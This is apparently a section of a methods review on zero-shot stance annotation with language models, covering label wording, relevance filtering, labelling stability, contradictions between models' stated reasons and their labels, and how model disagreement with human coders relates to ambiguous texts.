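*Long Live Fine-Tuning* attributes the gain on the water claim to the claim's distinctive vocabulary. The coding rules suggest another reason, because for that claim they counted public outrage and "anti-billionaire sentiment" as "belief". Someone who writes that billionaires are ruining the country has not said the claim is true, so a model could reasonably label the comment as not spreading misinformation. The label "outrage" conveys the coders' rule to the model. The researchers also chose the specific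 label names by reading the annotated comments and then tested them on those same comments, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Definitions affect stance counts in the same way. Koyama and colleagues counted any concern about water, electricity, cost or health as against data centres, and any mention of a benefit as in favour. A post saying that a data centre would bring in taxes and drain the river meets both conditions, and none of the three published rules specifies which takes priority. News is also counted as in favour under the benefits rule. One of the "favour" posts is a report that China has started building an underwater data centre.

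When Koyama and colleagues looked for supporters' reasons, they kept only 12 of the 96 favour posts and dropped the rest, which fitted no theme or seemed mislabelled. They don't report how many were mislabelled, but if half the 96 were really neutral, opponents would outnumber supporters by 5.1 to 1 instead of 2.6 to 1.

Khare and colleagues counted criticism of a government as a stance against its country. One commenter in an Indian community asked why the government had not evacuated villagers before the fighting. Under this rule, the comment would probably be labelled anti-India, though many readers would call the commenter a worried Indian. The rule is clear and coders can apply it consistently, but readers need to know it to interpret the finding that 18.5 per cent of comments were anti-India.

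### Zero-shot labels compared with a trained classifier

A model can also learn the coders' rules from labelled examples. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on four fifths of the 900 comments and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every comment was tested once. RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best zero-shot model with the general names.

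Part of this gap comes from the wording of the labels. With the topic-specific label names, Sonnet averaged 0.57 over the three claims, which reduced RoBERTa's lead to about 0.05. RoBERTa still scored higher than Sonnet on every claim.

The study recommends fine-tuning wherever labelled data is available, which makes sense for a long project on a fixed set of targets. But RoBERTa was trained and tested on comments about the same three claims, so its score does not measure how well it would do on a fourth. A zero-shot prompt can be adapted to a new claim in minutes, though the results above show that its accuracy might change a lot.

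### Label order, examples and batches

Li, Zhao and Scarton found that changing the order of the labels usually made little difference. Reordering a good set of label names never improved results by as much as 0.1 and sometimes worsened them by more than 0.2, but reordering a poor set could help a lot. They conclude that order is worth testing only if the researcher hasn't already tuned the names. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that capitalisation and punctuation can also affect accuracy.

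Adding labelled examples to the prompt helps on some datasets. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, added ten examples to a prompt for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Macro-F1 rose from 60.3 to 67.3 on tweets about company mergers and from 45.2 to 48.6 on German tweets about COVID-19 measures. On two other datasets, macro-F1 changed by only about a point. A prompt with labelled examples is no longer zero-shot, but the distinction isn't always clear. Khare and colleagues call their prompts zero-shot because the prompts contain no comments from the data, but they do include short invented phrases, some with the correct label attached.

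Beck and colleagues also asked the model to review its own label and change it if necessary. On the German tweets this raised the score by six points, mostly because the model changed labels to neutral. About 80 per cent of those tweets take no side, so such changes were likely to help. The review step made little difference on the more balanced datasets. A researcher who tunes a prompt on a balanced benchmark could therefore miss a change that improves the labelling of real search results, or adopt one that makes it worse.

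The effect of putting several texts in one request is less clear. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek received batches of different sizes in the ZS-CSD tests, so differences between their results could come from the batch size or the model. Batching could affect labels if the model compares the texts with one another. For example, it might label a mild complaint neutral because it follows several angry ones. Researchers can test for this by labelling a few hundred texts one at a time and again in shuffled batches.

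### Background about the topic or the author

Background information could help with texts like "Exactly what Dana said last night", but the results depend on the kind of information the researcher adds.

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, added a Wikipedia excerpt or web search results about the target to the prompt. Macro-F1 fell for all eight language models with either source on both COVID-19-Stance and SemEval-2016. On COVID-19-Stance, it fell by 1 to 15 points with Wikipedia and 3 to 18 with web search. The maximum drop of 27.9 reported in their abstract came from a version of the Wikipedia text into which they had inserted a stance against the target.

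To find the cause, Nguyen and Kim asked four of the models what stance the added text took. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model gave that stance to more tweets when the text was in the prompt, and more of the resulting changes were wrong than right. Prompts that told the model to reason step by step and not to adopt the text's stance still gave lower scores in most cases.

Beck and colleagues found that one kind of background usually helped, a short description of the target written by GPT-4o mini, such as what face masks are and why people wear them. Averaged over four models, these descriptions raised macro-F1 by 5.1 points on SemEval and 3.5 on the merger tweets, and lowered it by 0.4 on the German tweets. Descriptions of the tweet's own context lowered the average score on all four datasets, by between 1 and 4 points.

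The two studies can be reconciled because a short definition tells the model what the target is, while a longer text about a politician or a lockdown often contains praise or criticism that the model may attribute to the tweet's author. Beck and colleagues' results support this, since on three datasets descriptions of a tweet's context hurt performance when they contained words that express a stance.

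Adding up to ten other tweets by the same author to the prompt raised the average score by 4.5 points on COVID-19-Stance, left it unchanged on SemEval and lowered it by 3.2 points on the merger tweets. When the extra tweets turned a correct label on COVID-19-Stance into a wrong one, the new label was favour or against more than 90 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may have been switches between favour and against, but Beck and colleagues conclude that the model also assigns the author's general views to neutral tweets. That may be acceptable when the aim is to label users, but when the aim is to label texts, it replaces what the tweet says with a guess about the person.

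### Asking first whether the text is about the target

A two-step design separates off-topic texts from neutral ones. The model first decides whether a text concerns the target, then judges stance only for texts that do.

Khare and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter out irrelevant posts. Their 39 keyword searches returned 43,713 posts, many of them off-topic, since words like "ceasefire" and "nuclear" also match posts about other countries. The model judged from each post's title and first 100 words whether it dealt with relations between India and Pakistan. It kept 73 per cent of posts overall, ranging from 86 per cent in a community about Indian defence to 29 per cent in a general defence community. Without this step, 42 per cent of the downloaded comments would have come from irrelevant threads.

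Two people also labelled 200 posts, chosen to include many hard cases. The model wrongly kept two posts, so 97.1 per cent of those it kept were relevant. It wrongly dropped seven, so it kept 90.4 per cent of the relevant posts.

The model judged only posts, and each comment inherited its post's label, so a joke about cricket under a post about an airstrike still went on to the stance step. Khare and colleagues chose this approach because many comments make sense only within their thread. The stance step labelled 61.6 per cent of comments neutral toward India and 71.3 per cent neutral toward Pakistan. Those neutral labels cover off-topic replies, news, balanced views and comments with too little evidence to judge.

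Some on-topic texts take no stance, so the second step needs a neutral label even if the relevance check is perfect. Koyama and colleagues filtered their posts with simple rules instead of a model, removing gaming content, short posts with little engagement and posts without comments. This cut 1,257 posts to 798, and 57 per cent of the remaining posts took no side.

Errors in the first step, filtering for relevance, carry over into the stance results. Suppose a collection has 400 posts about the Main Street ban, of which 100 support it, 200 oppose it and 100 take no side. Support among posts that take a side is 33 per cent. If the filter drops 10 per cent of the posts in each group, 90 supporting and 180 opposing posts remain, and support is still 33 per cent. But a post that names the ban is easier to recognise as relevant than one that says "my mother can't walk that far from the car park".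 If opponents write more posts that don't name the ban, the filter might drop 5 per cent of supporting posts and 25 per cent of opposing ones. That leaves 95 and 150, and measured support rises to 39 per cent even if every stance label is correct.

A wrongly dropped post is lost, but a wrongly kept one can still be labelled neutral or off-topic in the second step. The first prompt should therefore tell the model to keep doubtful texts, and the second should include an off-topic label. In Khare and colleagues' sample, however, seven posts were wrongly dropped and only two wrongly kept. They also let the model use a post's score and number of comments to decide borderline cases, which could make popular posts more likely to be counted. Hand-labelling a sample of the dropped texts would show whether the first step drops more posts from one side than the other.

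### Consistency across runs, wordings and models

A prompt can give consistent labels when a researcher reruns it, rewords it without changing its meaning, or gives it to another model.

Labels vary between runs partly because models usually choose each word at random according to its probability. Calculations on parallel hardware also differ slightly each time, so labels can change even with the same settings. Labels change most often when two are almost equally likely, which should be common for ambiguous texts.

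Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measure how consistently a model labels text across repeated runs and different prompt wordings. To compare runs, they label up to 500 texts 30 times with one prompt, treat each run as a separate coder, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. To compare wordings, they have another model paraphrase the prompt and treat each paraphrase as a coder. They can adjust how closely the paraphrases follow the original. One test labels tweets about Trump as for or against, then adds "none" to see whether a neutral option makes the labels less stable.

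*Prompt Stability Scoring*, a set of slides on the method, recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 across repeated runs and reports that stability is low when the concept is unclear or the texts don't suit the question. A low score is therefore a reason to check the definitions before paying for hand labels. Label names also affect the result, so it is worth varying them among the paraphrases.

When most labels are neutral, alpha can be low even if two runs agree on nearly every post. Suppose two runs label 100 posts. Both label 94 neutral and 2 favour, and on the other 4 one run gives neutral and the other favour. They agree on 96 per cent of posts, but only 8 of the 200 labels are favour, so the disagreement expected by chance is also small, about 7.7 per cent. Alpha is 1 − 0.04/0.077, or 0.48, far below the threshold. The low value fairly reflects how unreliable the favour labels are, because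 only 2 of the 6 posts labelled favour in either run were labelled favour in both.

A high alpha doesn't show that the labels are right. The invented model in the first section measured support for the ban at 20 per cent when the reference figure was 10. If it gave the same labels 30 times, its alpha would be 1.00, but its estimate would still be double the reference figure. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical labels on repeated calls but had an F1 of 0.17 on belief with the general names. Low stability is a reason to reject a prompt, but high stability isn't enough to accept one. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* nevertheless describes stability as a useful shortcut for judging, without a validation procedure, whether a model can do the coding.

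Agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Three of the four models that labelled Bengali comments chose neutral far more often than people did, so they would often agree on the wrong label. A study that counts opinions can also usefully report how much its final percentages change between paraphrases of the prompt, because the labels of many texts can change without affecting the totals.

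### A sample prompt

The prompt below combines these pieces for the Main Street example, with separate labels for off-topic texts, texts with no position, mixed texts and texts whose stance the model cannot determine.

```
Decide what position the author of the text takes on the target.

For example, a prompt can name the target as "the proposal to ban cars from Main Street" and explain that the council may close the street to private cars, while buses and deliveries would still have access.

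Some texts express no position, and some are about something else. The stance label should reflect the author's own position, not that of people the author reports on. A cheerful or angry tone is not a position by itself.

Choose one label:
OFFTOPIC: the text has nothing to do with the ban.
FAVOUR: the author supports the ban, openly or by implication.
AGAINST: the author opposes the ban, openly or by implication.
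MIXED: the author supports and opposes parts of the ban, and
neither side clearly outweighs the other.
NONE: the text is about the ban but takes no side, for example
a news report or a question.
UNCLEAR: the author seems to take a side, but the text does not
show which.

Message the author is replying to, if any: [message]
Text: [text]

Answer with the label only.
```

Only some of its features have direct evidence from stance labelling.

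| Feature | Evidence on stance | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the target | Yes | Raised scores in most of Beck and colleagues' tests |
| One-word label names | Yes | Did about as well as longer names, but the best words depend on the model |
| Warning that some texts take no position | No | A similar warning greatly reduced invalid choices on exam questions |
| OFFTOPIC label | Partly | Researchers use it, but there is no comparison with a single neutral label |
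| UNCLEAR label | No | Models rarely used such a label correctly when classifying software projects |
| MIXED label | No | Khare and colleagues count balanced comments as neutral |
| Rule about reported views | No | Koyama and colleagues use a different rule, counting news of a rejected data centre as against |
| Message being replied to | No | The author's other tweets had mixed effects, but a parent message is more specific |

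A researcher who prefers two steps can check for off-topic texts in a separate first prompt and keep the OFFTOPIC label in the second prompt for any that the first one missed.

The untested labels need to be checked on hand-labelled texts that include several examples of each label, because a random sample may contain very few mixed or unclear texts. To compare the results with a three-label benchmark, the researcher has to merge OFFTOPIC, MIXED, NONE and UNCLEAR into neutral, but the published counts can still list them separately.

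## How models justify their labels, and when the reason contradicts the label

Many researchers ask for a rationale along with the label, as Koyama and colleagues did for the Reddit posts about data centres. Li and colleagues asked only for labels, so only the labels can be checked. A rationale sometimes supports a different label from the one the model gave. Researchers can find these errors, called rationale-label contradictions, without reference labels.

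### Label first or reason first

Each word that a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the order of label and reason matters. If the prompt asks for the label first, the model picks the label y from P(y | text) and then writes the reason r from P(r | text, y). The reason can justify the label but can't change it. If the prompt asks for the reason first, the model writes r from P(r | text) and then picks y from P(y | text, r), so the quality of the reason can make the label better or worse.

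Asking for a reason can change the label even when the reason comes last, because the model reads the whole prompt before writing anything. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. They used one prompt to get only a yes or no, and another to get the verdict followed by a short explanation. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 26.2 to 58.5 per cent in one benchmark and from 35.9 to 74.1 per cent in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs. Labels collected with reasons therefore need their own accuracy check, even if the researcher has already tested the same prompt without asking for reasons.

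Putting the reason first doesn't reliably make labels more accurate. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested both orders on questions about documents. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better with the label first, while the order made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with a reason before each answer. The reasons raised accuracy by more than 40 points on four sets of maths problems but lowered it on 11 tasks. Judging the stance of a short post involves few explicit steps, so the gains in maths probably don't carry over.

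Having a model write down its evidence before choosing a label may still help with texts that take no side. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models choose the better of two summaries. In most of the experiments, the two were paraphrases by the same model, so the right verdict was a tie. When the models gave a verdict followed by an explanation, they almost never called a tie. When they first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they called a tie on 82 to 94 per cent of the equal pairs. Choosing between equal summaries is like choosing a stance for a neutral text such as a council notice, so the approach could be worth trying for stance annotation. But these figures cover only pairs for which a tie was correct, so a model that always called a tie would have scored 100 per cent.

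The order of the label and the reason on the page also doesn't prove that the model arrived at them in that order. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimates how strongly a model already favours an answer at each step of its written reasoning. In one of the paper's maths examples, the model's probability for its answer passed 80 per cent at step 2, but the answer didn't appear in the text until step 6. Models with a reasoning mode reason before the visible reply, so a label at the top of the reply may come after a long analysis that the researcher never sees.

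### Four kinds of faulty reason

Here are four invented replies about the proposal to ban cars from Main Street. The model labelled every post "against".

| Post | Reason the model gave | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The council votes on the Main Street car ban on Tuesday at seven." | "The post announces a vote and expresses no opinion." | The reason finds no position, but the label takes a side |
| "I could hear the birds on Main Street during the trial closure. Bliss." | "The author enjoyed the street without cars and would welcome more of this." | The reason supports the opposite side |
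| "The mayor has handled this ban like an amateur." | "The author is sharply critical of the mayor." | The reason judges a different target |
| "Twenty minutes looking for a parking space again." | "The author says the ban is 'killing local shops'." | The post doesn't contain the quoted words |

The replies about the vote and the birds are strict contradictions, because each reason supports a label other than "against". The remark about the mayor supports no label, since someone can think the mayor incompetent and still want the ban. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a similar real case. A model considered a tweet's stance toward Kamala Harris and then labelled it as supporting Donald Trump. The correct label was neutral, and the paper attributes the error to the model's assumption that anyone who doesn't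 support one candidate must support the other.

Made-up quotations are the hardest problem to notice because the reason and the label agree perfectly. If the prompt asks for exact quotations, a short script can check whether they appear in the text, but it won't catch real quotations that are misused. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* gives the example of a post whose author "was against Nuclear power" but now thinks it should be in the mix. A model could quote the first remark accurately and still label the post wrongly. In the same study, Llama 3.1 picked out the words behind its own labels for 100 posts, and its choices matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 0.617. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because two careful people can also pick different words.

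### Reasons that fit the label but didn't produce it

An unfaithful reason agrees with the label but doesn't describe what led to it. Suppose a model labels the post "See you all at the meeting on Tuesday" as against the ban only because a shopkeepers' association wrote it. If the model then explains that the author is "rallying opponents", the reply gives no sign that the label was based on who wrote the post.

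A researcher has to change the input to find this fault. If the same words get the label "favour" when they come from a cycling club, the account name probably determined the label, whatever reason the model gives. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) develops this into a general test that compares the concepts that most affect a model's answer with the concepts its explanation mentions. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats the argument that such mismatches should be expected because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no information about how it arrived at that answer. A rationale is therefore better treated as a second statement about the text than as a record of how the model chose the label.

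Tapwal and colleagues measured how models' verdicts on summaries were affected by an irrelevant cue, a label attributing each summary to a language model or an older program. The models gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then another after seeing the true ones. With the ordinary prompt, the models changed their verdict in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, although the summaries were the same. With the quotations-first method, they did so in 5 to 22 per cent.

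The evidence that the explanations also adapted to the labels is weaker. The explanations changed a great deal even where the verdict stayed the same. But the highest score any model received for wording that leaned towards the label was about 0.43, where 0.5 means no lean either way. Tapwal and colleagues read this as strong alignment for that model, but that reading would need a comparison with the score for explanations written without labels. The changed verdicts are reason enough to keep account names, party labels and earlier annotations out of the prompt when the aim is to judge the text alone.

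### How often reasons contradict labels

The most direct counts of these contradictions come from code review. Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o whether each verdict agreed with its explanation, not whether the verdict was correct. The table shows the contradictions for the four models whose totals they give, over two prompts that asked for explanations.

| Model | Contradictions | Rejected the program, but the reason approved it | Accepted the program, but the reason found a fault |
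|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

Each model gave about 2,900 replies, so 2 to 5 per cent were contradictions. The share may be higher among replies that contained a reason, because one prompt required a reason only after a "no". GPT-4o also judged its own replies, which may have lowered its count of contradictions.

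Three of these models mainly accepted programs that their reasons criticised, and GPT-4o did the reverse. In a stance study, errors this lopsided would not cancel out, so their direction would matter more than their total when counting opinions.

Other tasks give very different rates, so a rate from one task is a poor guide to another. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers to a counting task and found that in 434 of them the number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Many of those replies described the counting without doing any. *READER* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, gave a reason that matched its verdict in every example checked.

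Few studies count how often a model's stance label contradicts its stated reason. *Chain of Stance* (2024) sorts the errors of four models into misread context, misread tone, weak logic and missing knowledge, but doesn't separate out the answers whose reason supported another label. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by scoring reasons separately from labels. It tested 12 models on 800 replies to social media posts, all with images, and asked how each reply responded to the post above it. Three language models then scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 against explanations written by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 4.9 for understanding each message but 4.3 for working out the stance between them, and it labelled 72 per cent of the replies correctly. The weakest model scored 4.4 and 4.1 for the two messages and 2.8 for the stance, and it labelled 35 per cent correctly.

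These averages suggest that models often interpret a text correctly but infer the wrong position from it. They don't measure how often a model's reason and label disagree on the same text, so researchers who want that figure for stance will usually have to measure it on their own data.

### Signs of error in the reason

A model's reasons for wrong labels differ from its reasons for right ones, even when the reasons don't contradict the label. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews, news articles and short encyclopedia-style descriptions, and explain each label. Patil also trained simple word-counting classifiers on the same tasks to identify which words in a text count for or against a label. On the news articles, explanations of correct labels mentioned 53 per cent of the strongest supporting words and 15 per cent of the strongest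 contradicting ones. For wrong labels, the figures were 47 and 25 per cent.

The reasons for wrong labels didn't necessarily contradict them. Patil's method section defines support relative to the simple classifier's prediction, which is often right when DeepSeek is wrong, so a "contradicting" word may support DeepSeek's mistaken label. When Patil deleted such words from the news articles, DeepSeek's accuracy rose to 87.7 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent when Patil deleted random words. Some of the reasons therefore seem to have cited words that misled the model. In stance annotation, the equivalent would be a model that wrongly labels a cheerful post as favourable and quotes the cheerful words as its reason.

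*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) used the wording of models' reasons to find wrong labels. Four models labelled what teachers said in maths lessons, for example as restating a pupil's answer or pressing for an explanation. The prompt asked for a reason only when a model found one of six such moves, which yielded 30,300 reasons. Each error was therefore either the wrong move or a move found where there was none, and the second kind resembles assigning a stance to a text that has none.

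Words such as "might", "could", "think" and "realise" were more common in the reasons for wrong labels. Reasons for correct labels contained more words such as "because", but only 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12. Most reasons of 20 or 30 words would contain none, so this difference is useless for judging a single label.

Wrong labels also came with longer reasons for most of the teaching moves, possibly because a false label takes more effort to defend. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) gave a model wrong labels to justify, and the reasons were redundant and muddled and contained misreadings of the text. But for the move in which a teacher asks pupils to respond to each other, correct labels came with longer reasons, because the reasons had to describe three people.

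Ahtisham and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict, from the words in the models' reasons, whether each label was right. Its accuracy was 81 per cent and its F1 was 0.83. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that right and wrong labels were split about 54 to 46, in one direction or the other, so roughly half of the models' labels were wrong. The same figures imply that the classifier caught between 76 and 85 per cent of the wrong labels, depending on which class the scores describe.

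Such a detector would give many false alarms in a study with better labels. Suppose 150 of 1,000 stance labels are wrong, and the detector catches 76 per cent of them and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest. It then flags 114 wrong labels and about 128 correct ones, so about 47 per cent of the flagged labels are wrong, compared with 15 per cent of labels picked at random.

The method also needs hand-labelled examples for each new task, because much of the useful vocabulary is specific to the task. For example, "verbatim" marks a correct "restating" label but has no obvious equivalent in stance. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Ahtisham and colleagues split the reasons at random, which could put different models' explanations of the same remark in both the training and test data. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were harder to detect than those by GPT-5 and o3, so a fluent reason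 is not good evidence that a label is correct.

### A test for mismatches

A researcher can count contradictions by having someone infer the label from the reason alone. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, did this for exam questions in six languages. They cut the final answer from each model's reasoning and had Llama 4 Scout pick the answer that the remaining text supported, or "inconclusive" if it supported none. *B-CARE* also hides the predicted label, but to score the evidence in the text itself. A version for stance could work like this:

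1. Collect a label and a reason for a few hundred texts, in separate fields.
2. Delete any statement of the label from the reason, and replace label names such as "favour" with a blank.
3. Give a reader, either a person or a second model, the target, the label definitions and the edited reason. Hide the original text and the label.
4. Have the reader choose the label that the reason supports, or "can't tell".
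5. Compare the reader's choices with the model's labels, and count each kind of mismatch separately.

The reader who infers a label from the reason must not see the post. Otherwise they can label the post directly, and a mismatch would only show that two readers disagree about it. Deleting the label from the reason should still leave enough to infer it. When *READER* masked the words "AI" and "human" in its reasons, a simple classifier could still recover the verdict from the remaining text.

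Jin and Chen's evaluator saw the verdict next to the reason, which is quicker but may lead the evaluator to read a vague reason as supporting the verdict. A 2026 stance system, *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection*, avoids this problem by having several models write two to four sentences of reasoning without giving a label. Another model then picks the label from the tweet and the reasoning. A researcher could adapt this set-up by hiding the tweet from the last model.

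The reader also makes mistakes, and these inflate the count. Let m be the true share of replies in which the reason supports another label. Suppose the reader flags a real mismatch with probability s and wrongly flags a matching reply with probability e. The observed rate is

o = ms + (1 − m)e,

and solving for m gives

m = (o − e) / (s − e).

If the reader flags 9 per cent of replies, catches 90 per cent of real mismatches (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of matching replies (e = 0.05), the true mismatch rate is 0.04 / 0.85, or 4.7 per cent. If e is 0.08, the true rate is only 1.2 per cent. Because the result depends so heavily on e, it needs to be estimated from replies where people agree that the reason and label match. With 200 such replies, an estimate of 5 per cent for e is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is large compared with a mismatch rate of 4.7 per cent. Estimating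 e separately for neutral labels is also worthwhile, because the reasons given for them may be harder to read.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) uses a low-effort version of this check, in which a rule-based program finds the answer a model settled on in its hidden reasoning. The study first tested the program on final answers whose class was already known, and the program's output matched that class in 90.7 per cent of replies. Only 34 per cent of the reasoning blocks stated an explicit answer, so the study could report only lower bounds. Stance rationales may often leave the conclusion unstated too, so the reader needs a "can't tell" option.

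Ovalle and colleagues' reader matched the human consensus on 62.5 per cent of 24 reasoning texts, a small sample that probably included many hard cases. They found mismatches between reason and label in 0.9 to 3.1 per cent of the English replies and 8.5 to 13.3 per cent of the Korean ones. Because the reader's accuracy is so uncertain, the comparisons between languages and between right and wrong answers are more informative than the exact rates.

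### Which half to trust

When a model's reason contradicts its label, something went wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which of the two is at fault. The label can be correct, as in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), where GPT-5 mini had to decide whether a grader's assessment was correct. Its reason rejected the grader's claim, but its verdict accepted the assessment, and the verdict was right.

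Ovalle and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often the label is wrong when the reason contradicts it. For Qwen2.5 72B in English, 11.2 per cent of answers were wrong, and 11.6 per cent of those had a mismatch between reason and label, so 1.3 per cent of all answers were both wrong and mismatched. Mismatched answers made up 3.1 per cent of the total, so about 42 per cent of them were wrong, compared with 11 per cent of all answers. The same calculation gives between 42 and 56 per cent across the six models in English.

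A mismatch therefore made an error about four times as likely, but roughly half of the mismatched answers were still correct. Automatically replacing each contradicted label with the one its reason supports would make many correct labels wrong. It is better to label the contradicted texts by hand. If there are too many, a random sample of 50 or so from each kind of mismatch will show whether the label or the reason is usually right for that model and target. This may differ between kinds of mismatch. A model that tends to answer "favour" regardless of the text may give sound reasons and poor labels on neutral posts, while a model that misreads sarcasm may get both wrong.

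Sorting the contradictions by kind also shows how much the published count could change. Suppose a model labels 200 of 1,000 posts as favour, but the reason it gives for 50 of them is that the author takes no position. Support is 15 per cent if the reasons are right and 20 per cent if the labels are right, and only a check of those 50 posts can settle it.

Agreement between reason and label is much weaker evidence that the label is correct. In Ovalle and colleagues' English results, between 87 and 97 per cent of the wrong answers had reasoning that supported them. Even when the label is right, a matching reason can be wrong. When Jin and Chen's models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations described the symptom correctly in more than 90 per cent of cases but identified the type of bug in only 38 to 75 per cent. Researchers who count the reasons people give for their views,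 as Koyama and colleagues did, need to check the reasons separately from the labels.

Some contradictions come from ambiguous text rather than from the model. The post "The ban should finish Main Street off nicely" can be read as praise or as sarcasm, and a model may explain one reading but return the label for the other. Hand labelling such a post won't show whether the explanation or the label is right, because careful people will also disagree about it.

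## Whether disagreement with humans is model error or ambiguous text

Most studies count every mismatch between a model's label and the human label as the model's mistake. This is fair when a model labels "The council votes on the Main Street car ban on Tuesday at seven" as support for the ban. It is less fair for "The ban should finish Main Street off nicely", because the score depends on which reading the coder happened to pick. Sometimes the coding rules cause the mismatch, for example when they don't cover mixed posts.

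Model error and ambiguous text lower an accuracy score in the same way, so the score can't distinguish them. The main evidence comes from studies in which several people label the same texts. If models disagree with people mostly on texts where people also disagree with each other, ambiguity is a plausible cause.

### The citizenship-question tweets

Li and Conrad (2024) ran an early test in *Advancing Annotation of Stance in Social Media Posts*. They sampled 1,000 tweets about whether the 2020 US census should ask people if they were citizens, and had ten crowd workers rate each one on a slider from −50 (the tweeter opposed the question) to 50 (the tweeter favoured it). They averaged the ten ratings and labelled averages of 17 or more "favor", −17 or less "oppose", and anything in between "neutral".

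They also used the standard deviation of the ten positions as a sign of how implicit the wording was. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B matched the human label less often when the standard deviation was high. On this question, each ten-point increase cut the odds of a match by about a third. Tweets opposing the citizenship question had a higher average standard deviation than tweets in favour (22.7 against 19.8), and the models were worse at recognising opposition. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.58 on opposition and 0.82 on support.

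Spread in the workers' answers can also come from carelessness. Li and Conrad allowed for differences between the groups of ten, but that doesn't remove the effect of one inattentive worker on a particular tweet. A wide spread also makes the reference label less reliable, because the average of ten scattered answers can easily fall on either side of a cut-off. Even a model that read every tweet correctly would match the label less often in those cases. The study shows that mismatches are more common on divisive tweets, but it doesn't establish whether the model or the workers were wrong.

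### Fourteen political science studies, coded again

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran a much larger test in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They chose one concept from each of 14 published studies, such as negative campaigning or climate change as a security threat, and drew 100 texts per study at random. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether each text fitted the concept, yes or no. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, did the same. Everyone used the same codebook, a short set of definitions and rules, and the students neither practised nor discussed difficult cases.

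To see where models departed from people, Nakamura and colleagues set aside each student's labels in turn. They called a text clear if the other two students agreed and ambiguous if they disagreed, then checked how often each model matched the student set aside. The table separates the seven studies with higher agreement among students from the seven with lower agreement.

| | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
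|---|---|---|
| Students with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students (alpha, without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models matching a student, clear texts | 89% | 81% |
| Models matching a student, ambiguous texts | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models, students unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, students split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

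The last two rows use the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. It gives 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders, and that much of the disagreement between them comes from ambiguous texts or rules. Models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the texts that people disagreed on tended to be the ones that models disagreed on too.

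The figures also leave considerable room for model error. With three students and two labels, every split is two against one. If the other two students disagree, the one set aside must be in the majority, so 66 per cent is how often the models sided with the majority on split texts. The 89 per cent includes cases where the student set aside was the lone dissenter. Without these cases, the match rate is roughly 93 per cent on texts where all three students agreed. Because these unanimous texts far outnumbered split ones (565 against 135 in the higher-agreement studies), they account, by this rough calculation, for nearly half of the models' departures from the majority label in those studies. In the lower-agreement studies the share was about a third.

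The models also mostly agreed on texts that divided people. A value of 0.25 is about what the formula gives when two of the 13 models dissent. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the students were by definition split two to one on these texts. Even so, models may often share one reading of a text that people read in two ways.

Nakamura and colleagues checked whether expertise would settle the difficult cases. Five specialists coded 20 texts from one of two studies, one on climate security and the other on World Bank loan conditions. For each study, the texts were the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The table shows how often members of each group gave the same label.

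| | Models agreed most | Models most divided |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Students | 93% | 60% |
| Models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The specialists had as much trouble as the students, which makes it less likely that the students struggled because they were unqualified. One study had only two specialists and the other had three, so the 60 per cent comes from very few pairs of people.

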